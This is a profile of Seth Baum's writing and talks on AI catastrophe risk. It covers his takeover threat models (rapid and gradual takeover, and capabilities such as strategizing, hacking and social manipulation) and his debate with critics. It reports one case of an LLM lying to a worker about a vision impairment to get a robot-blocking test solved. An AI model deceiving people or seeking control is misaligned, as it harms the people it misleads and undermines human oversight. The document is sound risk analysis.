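# Seth Baum's public commentary on AI risk

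## Who Seth Baum is and where he has spoken about AI

Seth Baum is an American risk researcher who studies catastrophes large enough to threaten human civilization, including those that artificial intelligence might cause. In 2011 he co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small nonprofit think tank, and he still directs it. He has written about AI for general readers since 2010, at first in magazines and on newspaper sites, and more recently in commentaries that GCRI publishes.

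Baum studied engineering and then worked on climate change before turning to AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of Rochester (optics and applied mathematics, 2003), a master's in electrical engineering from Northeastern University (2006) and a doctorate in geography from Pennsylvania State University (2012). His doctorate was about discounting, the practice in economics of giving costs and benefits less weight the further away they are, usually in time. Baum developed a version that also covers distance in space and applied it to decisions about adapting to climate change.

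AI was a serious side interest for Baum at that stage. In March 2009, while still a graduate student, he presented a survey of experts at a conference on advanced AI. That December he gave a talk titled "Artificial intelligence and risk: What should we believe?" to the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body in his field. He had already been writing for the public, with 18 pieces in a Boston street magazine between 2004 and 2007. When he taught an introductory geography course in the fall of 2009, 46 of his students published 49 opinion articles and letters in newspapers, most of them local.

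Baum met Tony Barrett, his co-founder at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. GCRI describes its work as a bridge between scholarship and professional practice in government and industry. It covers nuclear war, asteroids, climate change and pandemics together with AI because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. For example, nuclear explosives could push an incoming asteroid off course, but a program to keep them ready might also raise the risk of violent conflict. Baum published an analysis of that tradeoff in 2019. He and GCRI colleagues have also modeled the probability of nuclear war, using 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents. So when he writes about AI, he is usually comparing it, at least implicitly, with dangers that have a longer documented record.

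In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that the institute's team had peaked at five people in 2021–2022. Barrett left for a post at the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, which made Baum the only remaining member of the core team. He took full responsibility for the institute's size and said that he had considered closing it. GCRI commentary on AI from 2025 therefore probably reflects the views of one experienced researcher rather than a position agreed among a larger staff.

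### The basic terms

GCRI uses *global catastrophic risk* to mean the risk of an event large enough to significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, the notice for a talk Baum gave at Cambridge University in 2017, also mentions a particular interest in catastrophes that could alter civilization's long-term course. Baum (2015) explained in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm. He acknowledged that the term's overlap with some uses of "existential risk" had confused people.

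The AI terms describe levels of ability. *Narrow AI* is built for one task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that is intelligent across a broad range of domains. *Superintelligence* is AI that is smarter than humans across a wide range of cognitive domains. A system could in principle be general without being superintelligent if it could think about as many subjects as a person can, but no better. When Baum began writing about AI, every working system was narrow, so AGI and superintelligence were both still hypothetical.

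A *takeover catastrophe* is an outcome in which AI gains control of the world against human interests, whether or not it kills everyone. Superintelligence is a level of ability, so someone can expect it and still doubt that it would take over. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about whether it would.

### Articles for general readers

Baum has described outreach as one of GCRI's three main activities, alongside research and support for other people in the field. His popular writing on AI predates the institute. On 5 February 2010, *h+ Magazine* published "How long till human-level AI? What do the experts say?", which Baum wrote with Ted Goertzel and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The magazine was for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to extend human abilities), who already thought human-level AI was worth discussing.

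Baum reached a much broader audience with his next piece, a review of James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, about the dangers of advanced AI. *Scientific American*'s blog site published the review on 11 October 2013, and Yahoo News and The Huffington Post reprinted it. On 18 October 2016, the same site published "Should we let uploaded brains take over the world?" An uploaded brain is a human mind transferred to a computer. Baum also reviewed the economist Robin Hanson's book about uploaded brains for the journal *Futures*.

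In between, he wrote for readers who care about policy. He and Trevor White published "When robots kill" on the Guardian's Political Science blog on 23 June 2015. He was also a columnist for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It is aimed at the public, policymakers and scientists. Its free website has more than 500,000 readers a month, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, but that figure is from almost a decade after Baum's column. Baum lists thirteen Bulletin pieces from October 2014 to December 2016. Most concern nuclear weapons or other hazards, and only two have titles about AI or robots: "Stopping killer robots and other future threats" (22 February 2015) and "Tackling near and far AI threats at once" (6 October 2016).

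Baum's most widely published article is *Preventing an AI Apocalypse*, released on 16 May 2018 by Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. In it, Baum granted that the idea of machines killing us all is easy to dismiss while humans remain in control, but he sided with the experts who take it seriously. Eleven other outlets reprinted the article, including the Japan Times, the Khaleej Times in the United Arab Emirates, MarketWatch and papers in Rwanda, Cambodia, Oman and Taiwan. The World Economic Forum ran the same text under a gloomier headline, which began *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* and ended with advice to get ready for the worst. The reprints show that editors wanted the piece, but it is unknown how many people read it or changed their minds.

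He then largely stopped writing about AI for the public. His list of popular publications has only one entry on the subject between May 2018 and April 2025, a November 2021 post with Jonas Schuett on the Effective Altruism Forum about how companies govern AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Baum published no popular article on AI for the next two years, even as news coverage of it grew. His sole entry for 2023 is a piece in The Jersey Journal against expanding a highway. The gap is odd for someone who had been writing about advanced AI for more than a decade, and it meant he missed the period when general readers most wanted guidance.

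He returned to the subject on GCRI's website. Baum (2026) lists "Parsing AI risk in early 2025" (April 2025), "AI risk and strategy, early 2026" (April 2026) and "Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance" (July 2026), alongside a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk. An institute's website presumably draws people who already follow the field, a much smaller audience than a syndicated column can reach. But Baum can respond to events there within months and assume that his readers know the background.

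### How the popular pieces differ from the papers

Many of these articles have a corresponding academic publication. The h+ piece corresponds to a 2011 paper in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, "When robots kill" to a 2017 book chapter on liability law for robots, and the 2016 Bulletin essay to a 2018 paper in *AI & Society*. In each of these pairs, the popular version came out first. Journals are slow, so Baum may not have developed the ideas in that order, but the articles are clearly more than summaries of finished research. The order was reversed for large language models (LLMs), the AI models trained on very large amounts of text that power today's chatbots and agents. His paper on whether LLMs could cause a takeover catastrophe appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in July 2024, and the first commentary followed nine months later.

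Baum's papers mostly provide tools for organizing the problem, often without practical steps for readers to take. In 2017, Barrett and Baum published a model of the pathways by which an AI that repeatedly improves itself could lead to catastrophe. In *Publications*, Baum describes other papers that classify AGI projects or survey how nine types of actors can help steer corporate AI toward the public interest.

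In his Project Syndicate article, an opinion piece that presents no model, Baum argued that the whole international community should set standards, with the main research hubs leading. He suggested building on existing policies for narrow AI. In a passage carried by the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, he named a specific starting point, the bipartisan AI Caucus launched by John Delaney, a Democratic congressman from Maryland. Such detail is useful to a legislator's staff when the article appears, but it dates quickly.

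### Talks and podcasts

Baum has talked about AI in public for almost as long as he has written about it. On 14 January 2011 he gave a talk called "Aliens could take over the world, but robots are more likely to" at Nerd Nite, an evening of lighthearted lectures in Brooklyn. He had just co-written a paper on contact with extraterrestrials. In July and November 2017 he presented "How to (and how not to) avoid AI apocalypse" to Tech2025, a New York technology group. Later he spoke more often to effective altruists. He addressed the New York group on AI governance in August 2021 and presented "Limits of the value alignment paradigm" to the UC Berkeley group in April 2022. Value alignment is the project of giving AI systems human values.

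Baum has discussed AI on podcasts less than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit best known for its warnings about advanced AI, but its known episodes with him are about other topics. *Climate interview with Seth Baum* discusses whether the Paris climate agreement was a success. Another episode, which followed GCRI's 2018 report on the probability of nuclear war, features Baum and his co-author Robert de Neufville. A third discusses whether earthquakes could be a global catastrophic risk.

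Baum gave two general interviews that are undated. One was on the *NonProphets Podcast*, which de Neufville co-hosted and where he announced a conversation with Baum about forecasting and preventing global catastrophes. Baum was therefore speaking to a colleague rather than a skeptic. The other was on the Risky Science Podcast, hosted by Christopher Westfall, who owns the trade publication Risk Market News. It covered why markets struggle to price extreme events, with AI as one example alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear conflict. Baum's 2025 interview on "Artificial Intelligence and You", a podcast for a general audience, is the one that deals with AI at length.

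In *Bio*, Baum names the Associated Press, Deutsche Welle, NBC News, Politico, Vox and Wired among the outlets that have featured his work, but he does not break the list down by subject. Some of the coverage surely concerned AI, but his paper on extraterrestrials also attracted many reporters, so the list is weak evidence of his standing as a commentator on AI.

Baum returns to three ideas in his articles and interviews. The first is humility about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which he thinks is very uncertain and should be neither dismissed nor treated as settled. The second is cooperation between people who worry about today's AI and people who worry about much more capable future AI. The third is that advice should be practical enough to change policy. Since 2025, he has reconsidered whether officials or ordinary citizens should receive that advice.

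### Affiliations and funders

In 2013, the year of the *Scientific American* review, Baum said he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit focused on the dangers of superintelligence. His 2025 CV does not list the role. He has been a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2017 and a member of its advisory board since 2023.

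Baum gives amounts for GCRI's larger grants but cautions that the list is selective. The biggest source is the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation, whose six grants from 2017 to 2022 total $975,000, all for AI projects. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports many groups working on AI risk, gave $450,000 in four grants between 2020 and 2024, one of them jointly with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In 2015 GCRI received $100,000 to study safe ways of developing superintelligence. Baum lists the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy together as the source of that grant. Musk co-founded OpenAI later that year. The Department of Homeland Security grants on the list total $185,000, for work on emerging technologies and computer security.

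Most of these private donors take catastrophic AI seriously, which gives an institute that depends on their gifts a reason to do the same. There is little sign that this pushed Baum toward alarm. In his analysis of LLMs, he concluded that the models of the time fell short of what a takeover would require. The money may have had more influence on his choice of subject. When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute set out to raise $1.5 million for its leadership team, it reported that it already had $250,000, enough to cover Baum and de Neufville through 2019 for research and outreach on AI. The sum matches an Irlam grant for "2019 AI Projects". Baum wanted an institute that worked across all the great risks, and in the annual report for 2024 he complained that the field preferred targeted work on single ones. By then the large AI grants on his list had ended, and the only entry after 2022 is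 $53,000 from Tallinn.

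## Humility about how likely an AI catastrophe is

Baum says openly that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and argues that this uncertainty can itself be a reason to act. He still takes positions on the risk. In 2018 he told Project Syndicate's readers that it was high enough to merit a concerted policy response, and in 2024 he gave his own view that the risk from LLMs was low. He treats the absence of proof as a reason to keep looking, rather than as grounds for dismissing the risk.

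His views are also far from those of people who are sure of disaster. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the research scientists at the institute, which Baum once advised, think that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". Baum has published nothing that firm about recent LLMs.

### The case for concern in 2013

Baum made his basic argument in his Scientific American review of James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, he wrote, and even AGI researchers were divided about what would happen and when. Barrat was convinced that trouble lay ahead, but Baum was "not so sure", because AI might turn out less transformative than Barrat expected. Still, after years of thinking about it, Baum could not rule out "some major AI event". He concluded that even an outside chance deserved serious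 attention because the stakes could not be higher.

Baum wrote that the chance of an AI catastrophe "is not small", and he rated it much higher than the chance of a major asteroid impact. NASA and the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to asteroid defense, already gave asteroids serious attention, so he argued that AI should get a lot more.

Baum's asteroid comparison sets a low bar. An asteroid a kilometer or more across hits Earth roughly once in half a million years, or about one chance in 5,000 per century. A reader could put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a thousand, find Barrat badly overwrought, and still accept the comparison. But the AI side of it is a judgment, because there are no past AI takeovers to count the way geologists count craters. A higher probability also doesn't settle how much attention a risk should get, since that depends partly on what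 the attention would achieve, such as finding asteroids with telescopes. Baum's main complaint about Barrat's book was that it spent only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about AI.

In 2013, Baum's doubt was mostly about whether superintelligence would arrive. If it did, he thought extinction "or some other evil" was the more likely result, because such a system would do exactly what its designers told it to do. For example, an AI whose only goal was to win at chess might convert the galaxy into a computer for calculating moves.

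Baum compared AI with climate change in the 1970s and 1980s, when a few researchers could see the trends and the public paid little attention. The clearest trend in AI was Moore's Law, under which computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. He thought AI could even trump climate change, whose worst effects would take centuries, while a transformative AI might come within a few decades, "or maybe even ten years".

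This was a very good forecast of what would make the news but a weaker argument about danger. Climate scientists were measuring the gas that causes the warming, while Moore's Law describes computing power and cannot show whether a powerful AI would take over. Baum admitted that AI lacked the scientific consensus that climate change had, and it still lacks one. Thirteen years later, Bremmer (2026) wrote in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* that the answer depends on whom you ask and when.

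### The survey behind the disagreement

Baum had measured some of this disagreement himself. In 2009 he, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at an AGI conference when AI would pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's), do third-grade schoolwork, do Nobel-quality research, and surpass humans. The respondents disagreed about the dates and even the order of these milestones, but most expected human-level AI within decades. Baum (2026) describes the results as "widely varying expert projections".

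The survey's 21 respondents do not represent the whole AI field, since they were attending an AGI conference and presumably thought AGI was worth pursuing. This limits what the survey can show about timing, but it suits Baum's purpose of showing that even enthusiasts disagreed. Disagreement about dates is weaker evidence about danger, since people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether AI will take over.

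### Shermer's objections

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made the opposite case in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He began with five conditions from the engineer Alan Winfield, all of which must be met for an AI apocalypse to happen: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to fully understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to pull the plug.

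This is a good reason to assign the risk a lower probability, but not to ignore it. If each of the five steps has a one in three chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.4%, some twenty times the asteroid figure. Winfield called the risk improbable but "not impossible", and Baum could agree with that. The chain also describes only one route to disaster. For example, people might gradually hand the economy over to AI without any system ever rewriting itself.

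Shermer also argued that AI was developing slowly enough for people to add safeguards at each stage. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection about speed has held up the worst, because AI has progressed much faster since 2017 than he expected.

Shermer next repeated the psychologist Steven Pinker's charge that doomsayers project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and added that an AI that wants something must have emotions. Neither point applies to the chess example, in which the AI has no urge to dominate anyone and does damage as a side effect of pursuing the goal its designers gave it. A goal here is whatever the system optimizes, which doesn't require feelings.

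Shermer ended by citing the "zero percent historical success rate" of apocalyptic predictions. That record is a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts an apocalypse on a specific date. It is much less informative about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction, and it would count equally against asteroid defense. Baum was also not predicting an apocalypse. He and Shermer disagreed mainly about whether the work on safeguards could wait.

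### Does "cannot be ruled out" prove too much?

A risk needs more than enormous stakes and a bare possibility to deserve a research institute, since nobody can rule out zombies either. Baum evidently enjoys this problem. *Updates* (Baum, 2026) lists a talk he gave about death and probability theory on Friday the 13th of October 2017. In the title, he warned that the audience might die from an exploding tire or at the hands of mythical creatures, including zombies and mermaids.

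The same reasoning was still in use in 2026. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, since the world population is above eight billion, but the 0.1% is a supposition, and supporters of any other cause could also suppose a small reduction.

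Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticized arguments of this kind using a standard formula from risk analysis, R = H × E × V, where R is risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Benthall granted that E is vast, since it includes every future human life, but argued that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. That leaves H undefined, and multiplying it by a huge E gives no usable answer.

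Baum's best reply is that he can point to a mechanism and to well-informed people who take it seriously, so he does not rely on bare possibility. In his later work he cites Toby Ord and colleagues for the idea that a risk can deserve study even when experts agree that it is minimal, because the experts may be wrong. If the skeptics are right with probability q, and the risk is a if they are right and b if they are wrong, the total risk is qa + (1 − q)b. Someone who is 90% sure the skeptics are right, and who sees no risk if they are right and a 5% risk if they are wrong, should put the total at 0.5%. For zombies the second term is negligible because there is no serious case against the skeptics.

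But the formula cannot determine b, which has to come from a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Benthall was asking for such an account, and the 2013 review gave one only in outline.

### Uploaded brains

Baum's October 2016 essay, "Should we let uploaded brains take over the world?", concerned a more exotic possibility, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computers run copies of human brains and the copies do nearly all the work. There is no track record for estimating how likely that is. In his title, Baum asked instead whether people should allow it, and a person can have a view on that without estimating a probability.

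The title also distinguishes control from harm. Uploaded brains could run the world without causing a catastrophe, at least if people had good reason to welcome them. Baum later made the same distinction about LLMs.

### Could LLMs take over?

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) supplied much of the detail missing from the review. It described two kinds of takeover. In a rapid takeover, a single system gains enormous abilities and defeats all opposition. In a gradual one, people entrust more and more of the economy to many connected systems, until people can no longer switch the systems off or support themselves without them. Baum listed seven characteristics that an AI might need to take over, the first six from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and compared them with what LLMs could do.

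| Characteristic | What it means | Baum's finding on the LLMs of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own abilities, for example by rewriting its code | Worked in a few narrow domains; large gap |
| Strategizing | Planning toward distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, but unreliable |
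| Hacking | Exploiting security flaws to pursue its own goals | A useful tool for people, not an independent attacker |
| Technology research | Inventing technologies that give it power over people | Helpful to human scientists; large gap |
| Economic productivity | Earning resources, or making human workers unnecessary | Some promise, probably a limited contribution |
| Dangerous goals | Pursuing ends that lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unresolved |

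The seven fit into what Baum called a highly simplified model:

R = P_T × P_K

Here R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the AI can take over, which depends on the first six characteristics, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it can, which depends on its goals. He gave no numbers for either probability.

Some of Baum's evidence came from a simple test of GPT-4, then a leading model. Researchers had asked it for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". It offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to nonsense. Baum took this as a failure of planning, and he thought planning was arguably the most important ability for a takeover. The models did better at manipulation. One LLM reportedly told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve an online test meant to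 keep out robots.

On his website, Baum now says that LLMs fell short on all seven characteristics, but his paper is less definite about goals. An LLM's objective is to predict the next piece of text, and in principle it could do that better by seizing all the world's computers. It may have no notion of a world outside the text, and so would never try. But Baum pointed out that such an LLM probably could not take over anyway, and that one that did understand the world might well have dangerous goals. The two factors in the equation may therefore rise together, because a better understanding of the world would make a system more able to take over and also remove one reason to think it would not try.

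He concluded that existing LLMs had a low, "perhaps very low", probability of being able to take over. He would not say zero, because researchers might have missed some abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and an LLM might hide what it can do. He found future LLMs harder to judge because researchers disagreed about whether deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, could ever produce every kind of intelligence. He gave some weight to the view that larger models would do so. He warned readers against relying heavily on any one expert, including himself. Although he had co-authored the 2009 survey, he also doubted that surveys would help, since there may be no experts on some questions about future AI.

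Baum also cited uncertainty as a reason for restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, had called for a worldwide halt to new LLMs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centers. Baum replied that such a policy could raise the risk of nuclear war and might not be justified when models were so far from being able to take over. He preferred to watch for warning signs and be ready to do more.

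### Skepticism in 2025

In "Parsing AI risk in early 2025", published in April 2025, Baum noted that experts disagreed sharply, and he sided with the skeptics because of the "bags of heuristics" theory of how LLMs work. According to the theory, an LLM learns a large collection of narrow rules of thumb for a task rather than one general method, and together these rules give the right answer most of the time.

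Someone who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length. A bag of heuristics might instead contain a rule for the last digit, another for the rough size of the answer, and many more for common pairs of numbers. It would do well on ordinary sums but fail on unusual ones for no obvious reason. If LLMs work this way, high test scores are little evidence of how they would handle something as unfamiliar as taking over the world while people tried to stop them.

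Many researchers shared his doubts at the time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce general intelligence.

The theory is less reassuring than it first seems. It describes how a model gets its answers but sets no limit on how many rules the model can learn or how much it can do with them. People use rules of thumb too. The theory also covers only LLMs on their own, and Baum had written in 2024 that the greater danger might come from systems that combine an LLM with other software to make up for its weaknesses.

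### The evidence in 2026

In his next assessment, "AI risk and strategy, early 2026", published in April 2026, Baum reported "mixed progress" over the previous year and devoted the rest to strategy. On his website that July, he still called an LLM takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty".

Several of the 2024 findings that supported this view are now out of date. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* relays a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time, up from 10% in early 2024. Such tasks usually take several steps, so the result is also evidence about planning, and better evidence than GPT-4's trouble with reversible sentences. *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that the leading models increase the speed, scale and complexity of cyberattacks.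 On research, Gowers reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

All of this bears on only part of P_T. Baum was concerned with an AI that hacks for its own purposes, whereas one that helps a criminal break into a bank is a tool, however good it is. An AI can also do well on tests and fail in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that would not exist when the hospital needed the prediction. But tests can miss real abilities too. According to the National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity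 risks*, AI's cyber abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, which is a problem for a strategy of watching for warning signs.

Baum had called for a tougher response if such signs appeared, and some well-informed people think it is now time for one. He took his gradual takeover scenario partly from a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Benthall is suspicious of the timing of such warnings because AI companies are about to sell shares to the public. Baum considered a similar suspicion in 2024 and found it plausible, but noted that companies have usually played down the dangers of their products.

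Others are willing to give numbers. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports tentative estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the risk of takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. If Baum is right that there may be no experts on such questions, these figures are informed guesses. But they are easier to dispute and compare than a word like "unlikely", which could mean 1% or 30%, and a government would be right to treat those two risks very differently.

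## Common ground between present and future AI concerns

In his Bulletin essay "Tackling near and far AI threats at once", Baum (2016) argued that nobody has to choose between addressing present and future AI dangers, because some actions help with both. Experts who worry about AI often disagree about which to address first. Some want to prepare for superintelligence even if it is decades away, while others want to fix the systems that courts, hospitals and employers already use.

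### The case for each side

Baum's example of the near-term side was Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft. In her June 2016 New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Crawford called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while sexism and racism were entering the algorithms that sort people.

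She made a fuller case in *Nature* that October with the law professor Ryan Calo, objecting that hospitals and courts were already using AI without an agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people (Crawford and Calo 2016). Judges were using software that wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white ones. Another program, for predicting complications from pneumonia, recommended sending asthma patients home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, and the program classed them as low risk. These harms are not speculative, and the people who suffer them need help before the debate about superintelligence is settled.

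The long-term case rests on the principle that all lives count equally, which Crawford might well accept. Baum (2018) sets out the argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, the academic version of the essay. If future lives count as much as present ones, and there could be far more of them, then anything that might end civilization matters enormously, even if it is improbable and distant. Baum admitted that this can seem harsh. Biased sentencing ruins lives today but may change little over centuries, so someone who followed the argument to its conclusion would disregard the problem. He found it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to fight racial bias and others to ignore it.

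### Three measures for both

Baum's first proposal was to change what AI researchers value. Much of their work, such as image recognition, aimed to improve the technology itself, and some people trying to build superintelligence gave just as little thought to consequences. Baum backed the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wanted "alignment of AI systems with human objectives" to be central to the field. People worried about biased sentencing or AI takeover will struggle to be heard as long as the field values ability for its own sake.

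He also wanted more research on negative side effects. In the near term, society may want to stop a drone that hunts terrorists from killing civilians. In the long term, it may need to stop a superintelligence built to work on the stock market from physically attacking people. The two problems have a similar structure. Suppose the designers really want a system to maximize

V = G − λS

where G is progress toward its goal, S is the harm it does along the way, and λ is how much they mind that harm. If they specify only G, the system behaves as if λ were zero. Adding S is difficult because nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

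Present and future AI concerns overlap only in part. A drone may kill civilians because it mistakes them for terrorists, or because its commanders accept those deaths, and better research on side effects would fix neither problem. A superintelligence might also find loopholes in whatever measure of S its designers chose, which a drone could not do. But Baum had some support from technical researchers. In August 2016 the Future of Life Institute published an interview with him and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing unintended harm from AI and now runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thought that the problems in the paper applied to both near-term and long-term AI, and he said that people on both sides had praised it.

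Baum's third measure was government policy. Existing transport laws covered self-driving cars, but he thought that new uses of AI needed their own rules, and governments had few people able to write them. Computer scientists had less of a tradition of advising government than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers. Many people in the industry disliked regulation on principle, and private salaries kept experts out of public jobs. Baum argued that closer links would also help companies, since officials who don't understand AI may restrict it unnecessarily. This is the most persuasive of his proposals, because an official who knows how AI systems fail will be useful whichever failure comes next. However, Baum later had doubts about how much advising officials can achieve.

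### Whether the camps have to compete

Concerns about present and future AI are easy to reconcile, since believing that sentencing software is biased is no reason to think an AI takeover less likely. It is also fairly clear that some measures address both. Baum went further and suggested that the two camps need not compete, which is much harder to defend because money, attention and political time are limited.

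In the 2018 paper, he reasoned that if some activities address both concerns, the debate is unnecessary because both positions lead to the same prescriptions. That follows only if both sides rank the shared activities first. For example, if a foundation had a million dollars to spend, a near-term advocate might most want it to fund audits of court software, while a long-term advocate might most want it to fund tests of whether people can still control advanced models. Both might rank research on side effects second. The foundation could fund that research and leave both fairly content, but each would still have a good reason to argue for their first choice.

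The best evidence is on public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI risk. Concern about present harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as proof that the distraction charge is untrue. The result refutes the idea that ordinary people can hold only one AI worry at a time. But Crawford was complaining about money and conferences, and an experiment on what people worry about cannot show how donors and editors divide their resources.

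Whether near-term AI and superintelligence compete for money depends on the funder. Baum pointed out that for people who care most about the long term, superintelligence competes with nuclear war and climate change, not with near-term AI. If such a donor lost interest in superintelligence, the money would probably go to preventing some other catastrophe rather than to work on court software. A government agency with a single budget for AI research does have to choose between near-term AI and superintelligence. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and corporations to invest much more in studying AI's social effects, and agreement on shared measures would not guarantee that investment.

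Political time may be the scarcest of the three, because legislatures pass few laws about any one technology. An article in Lawfare argues that rules on immediate harms can lay the groundwork for rules on more advanced AI, since lawmakers can amend an existing law instead of writing a new one. This favors Baum's approach if advanced AI arrives slowly. If it could become dangerous within a few years, a legislature that starts by regulating hiring software may not amend the law in time.

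### What the 2018 paper adds

In the paper, Baum calls the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and explains how they formed. Early AI researchers expected human-level machines soon. When these didn't appear, most of the field turned to narrow tasks and came to see grand predictions as a threat to its respectability. Some presentists were therefore defending their profession more than the people AI harms, and Baum thought Crawford had more in common with many futurists than with these presentists.

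He therefore proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want to develop it for its effects on society. To demonstrate, he rewrote Crawford's passage, making "intellectual triumphalism" the distraction and putting the existential threat at the end as one more serious issue. The rewrite is clever, but it drops her complaint that the existential threat was getting the attention that present harms needed. Societalists would not all agree on what to do, either, since a researcher can build superintelligence out of a sincere devotion to benefiting society.

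The paper is also more tactical than the essay. Baum advised campaigners to emphasize near-term AI, because researchers and officials already care about it. He expected the resulting norms to last, as norms against slavery and racism have. Researchers who learned to think about social effects now would then still do so when the AI now considered long-term arrives, and some might also come to care about future generations. For policy, he suggested fellowships that place AI experts in government, and rules general enough to survive technical change, such as a rule to choose whichever AI design benefits society more. That rule would last, but a company could claim that almost anything complied with it.

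Later research supports the advice about emphasis. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, but that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The danger for someone in Baum's position is that people worried about jobs may be satisfied with job protection and never become concerned about superintelligence.

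Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh cited Baum in a commentary that called the divide between present and future AI concerns a mistake. *Bridging the gap* borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without agreeing on why. In 2020, Baum tried another approach in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, proposing that the period between the near and long term matters to both camps and could bridge the divide.

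*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed a network of over 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics research are mostly separate, with only fragile connections between them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found several research problems that both fields work on. Baum was apparently right that common ground exists, but too hopeful that pointing it out would bring people together.

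He returned to the subject in his two-part interview on "Artificial Intelligence and You" in April 2025. According to the show notes from AI and You, the first part covered near-term versus long-term value, and AI as both a "horizontal" and a "vertical" risk, presumably meaning that AI is a factor in many other dangers and also a danger in its own right. The interview also covered AI that sways voting blocs, which is both a present and a future concern. The second part, in AI and You's *Guest* (2025), included national bias in models and coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

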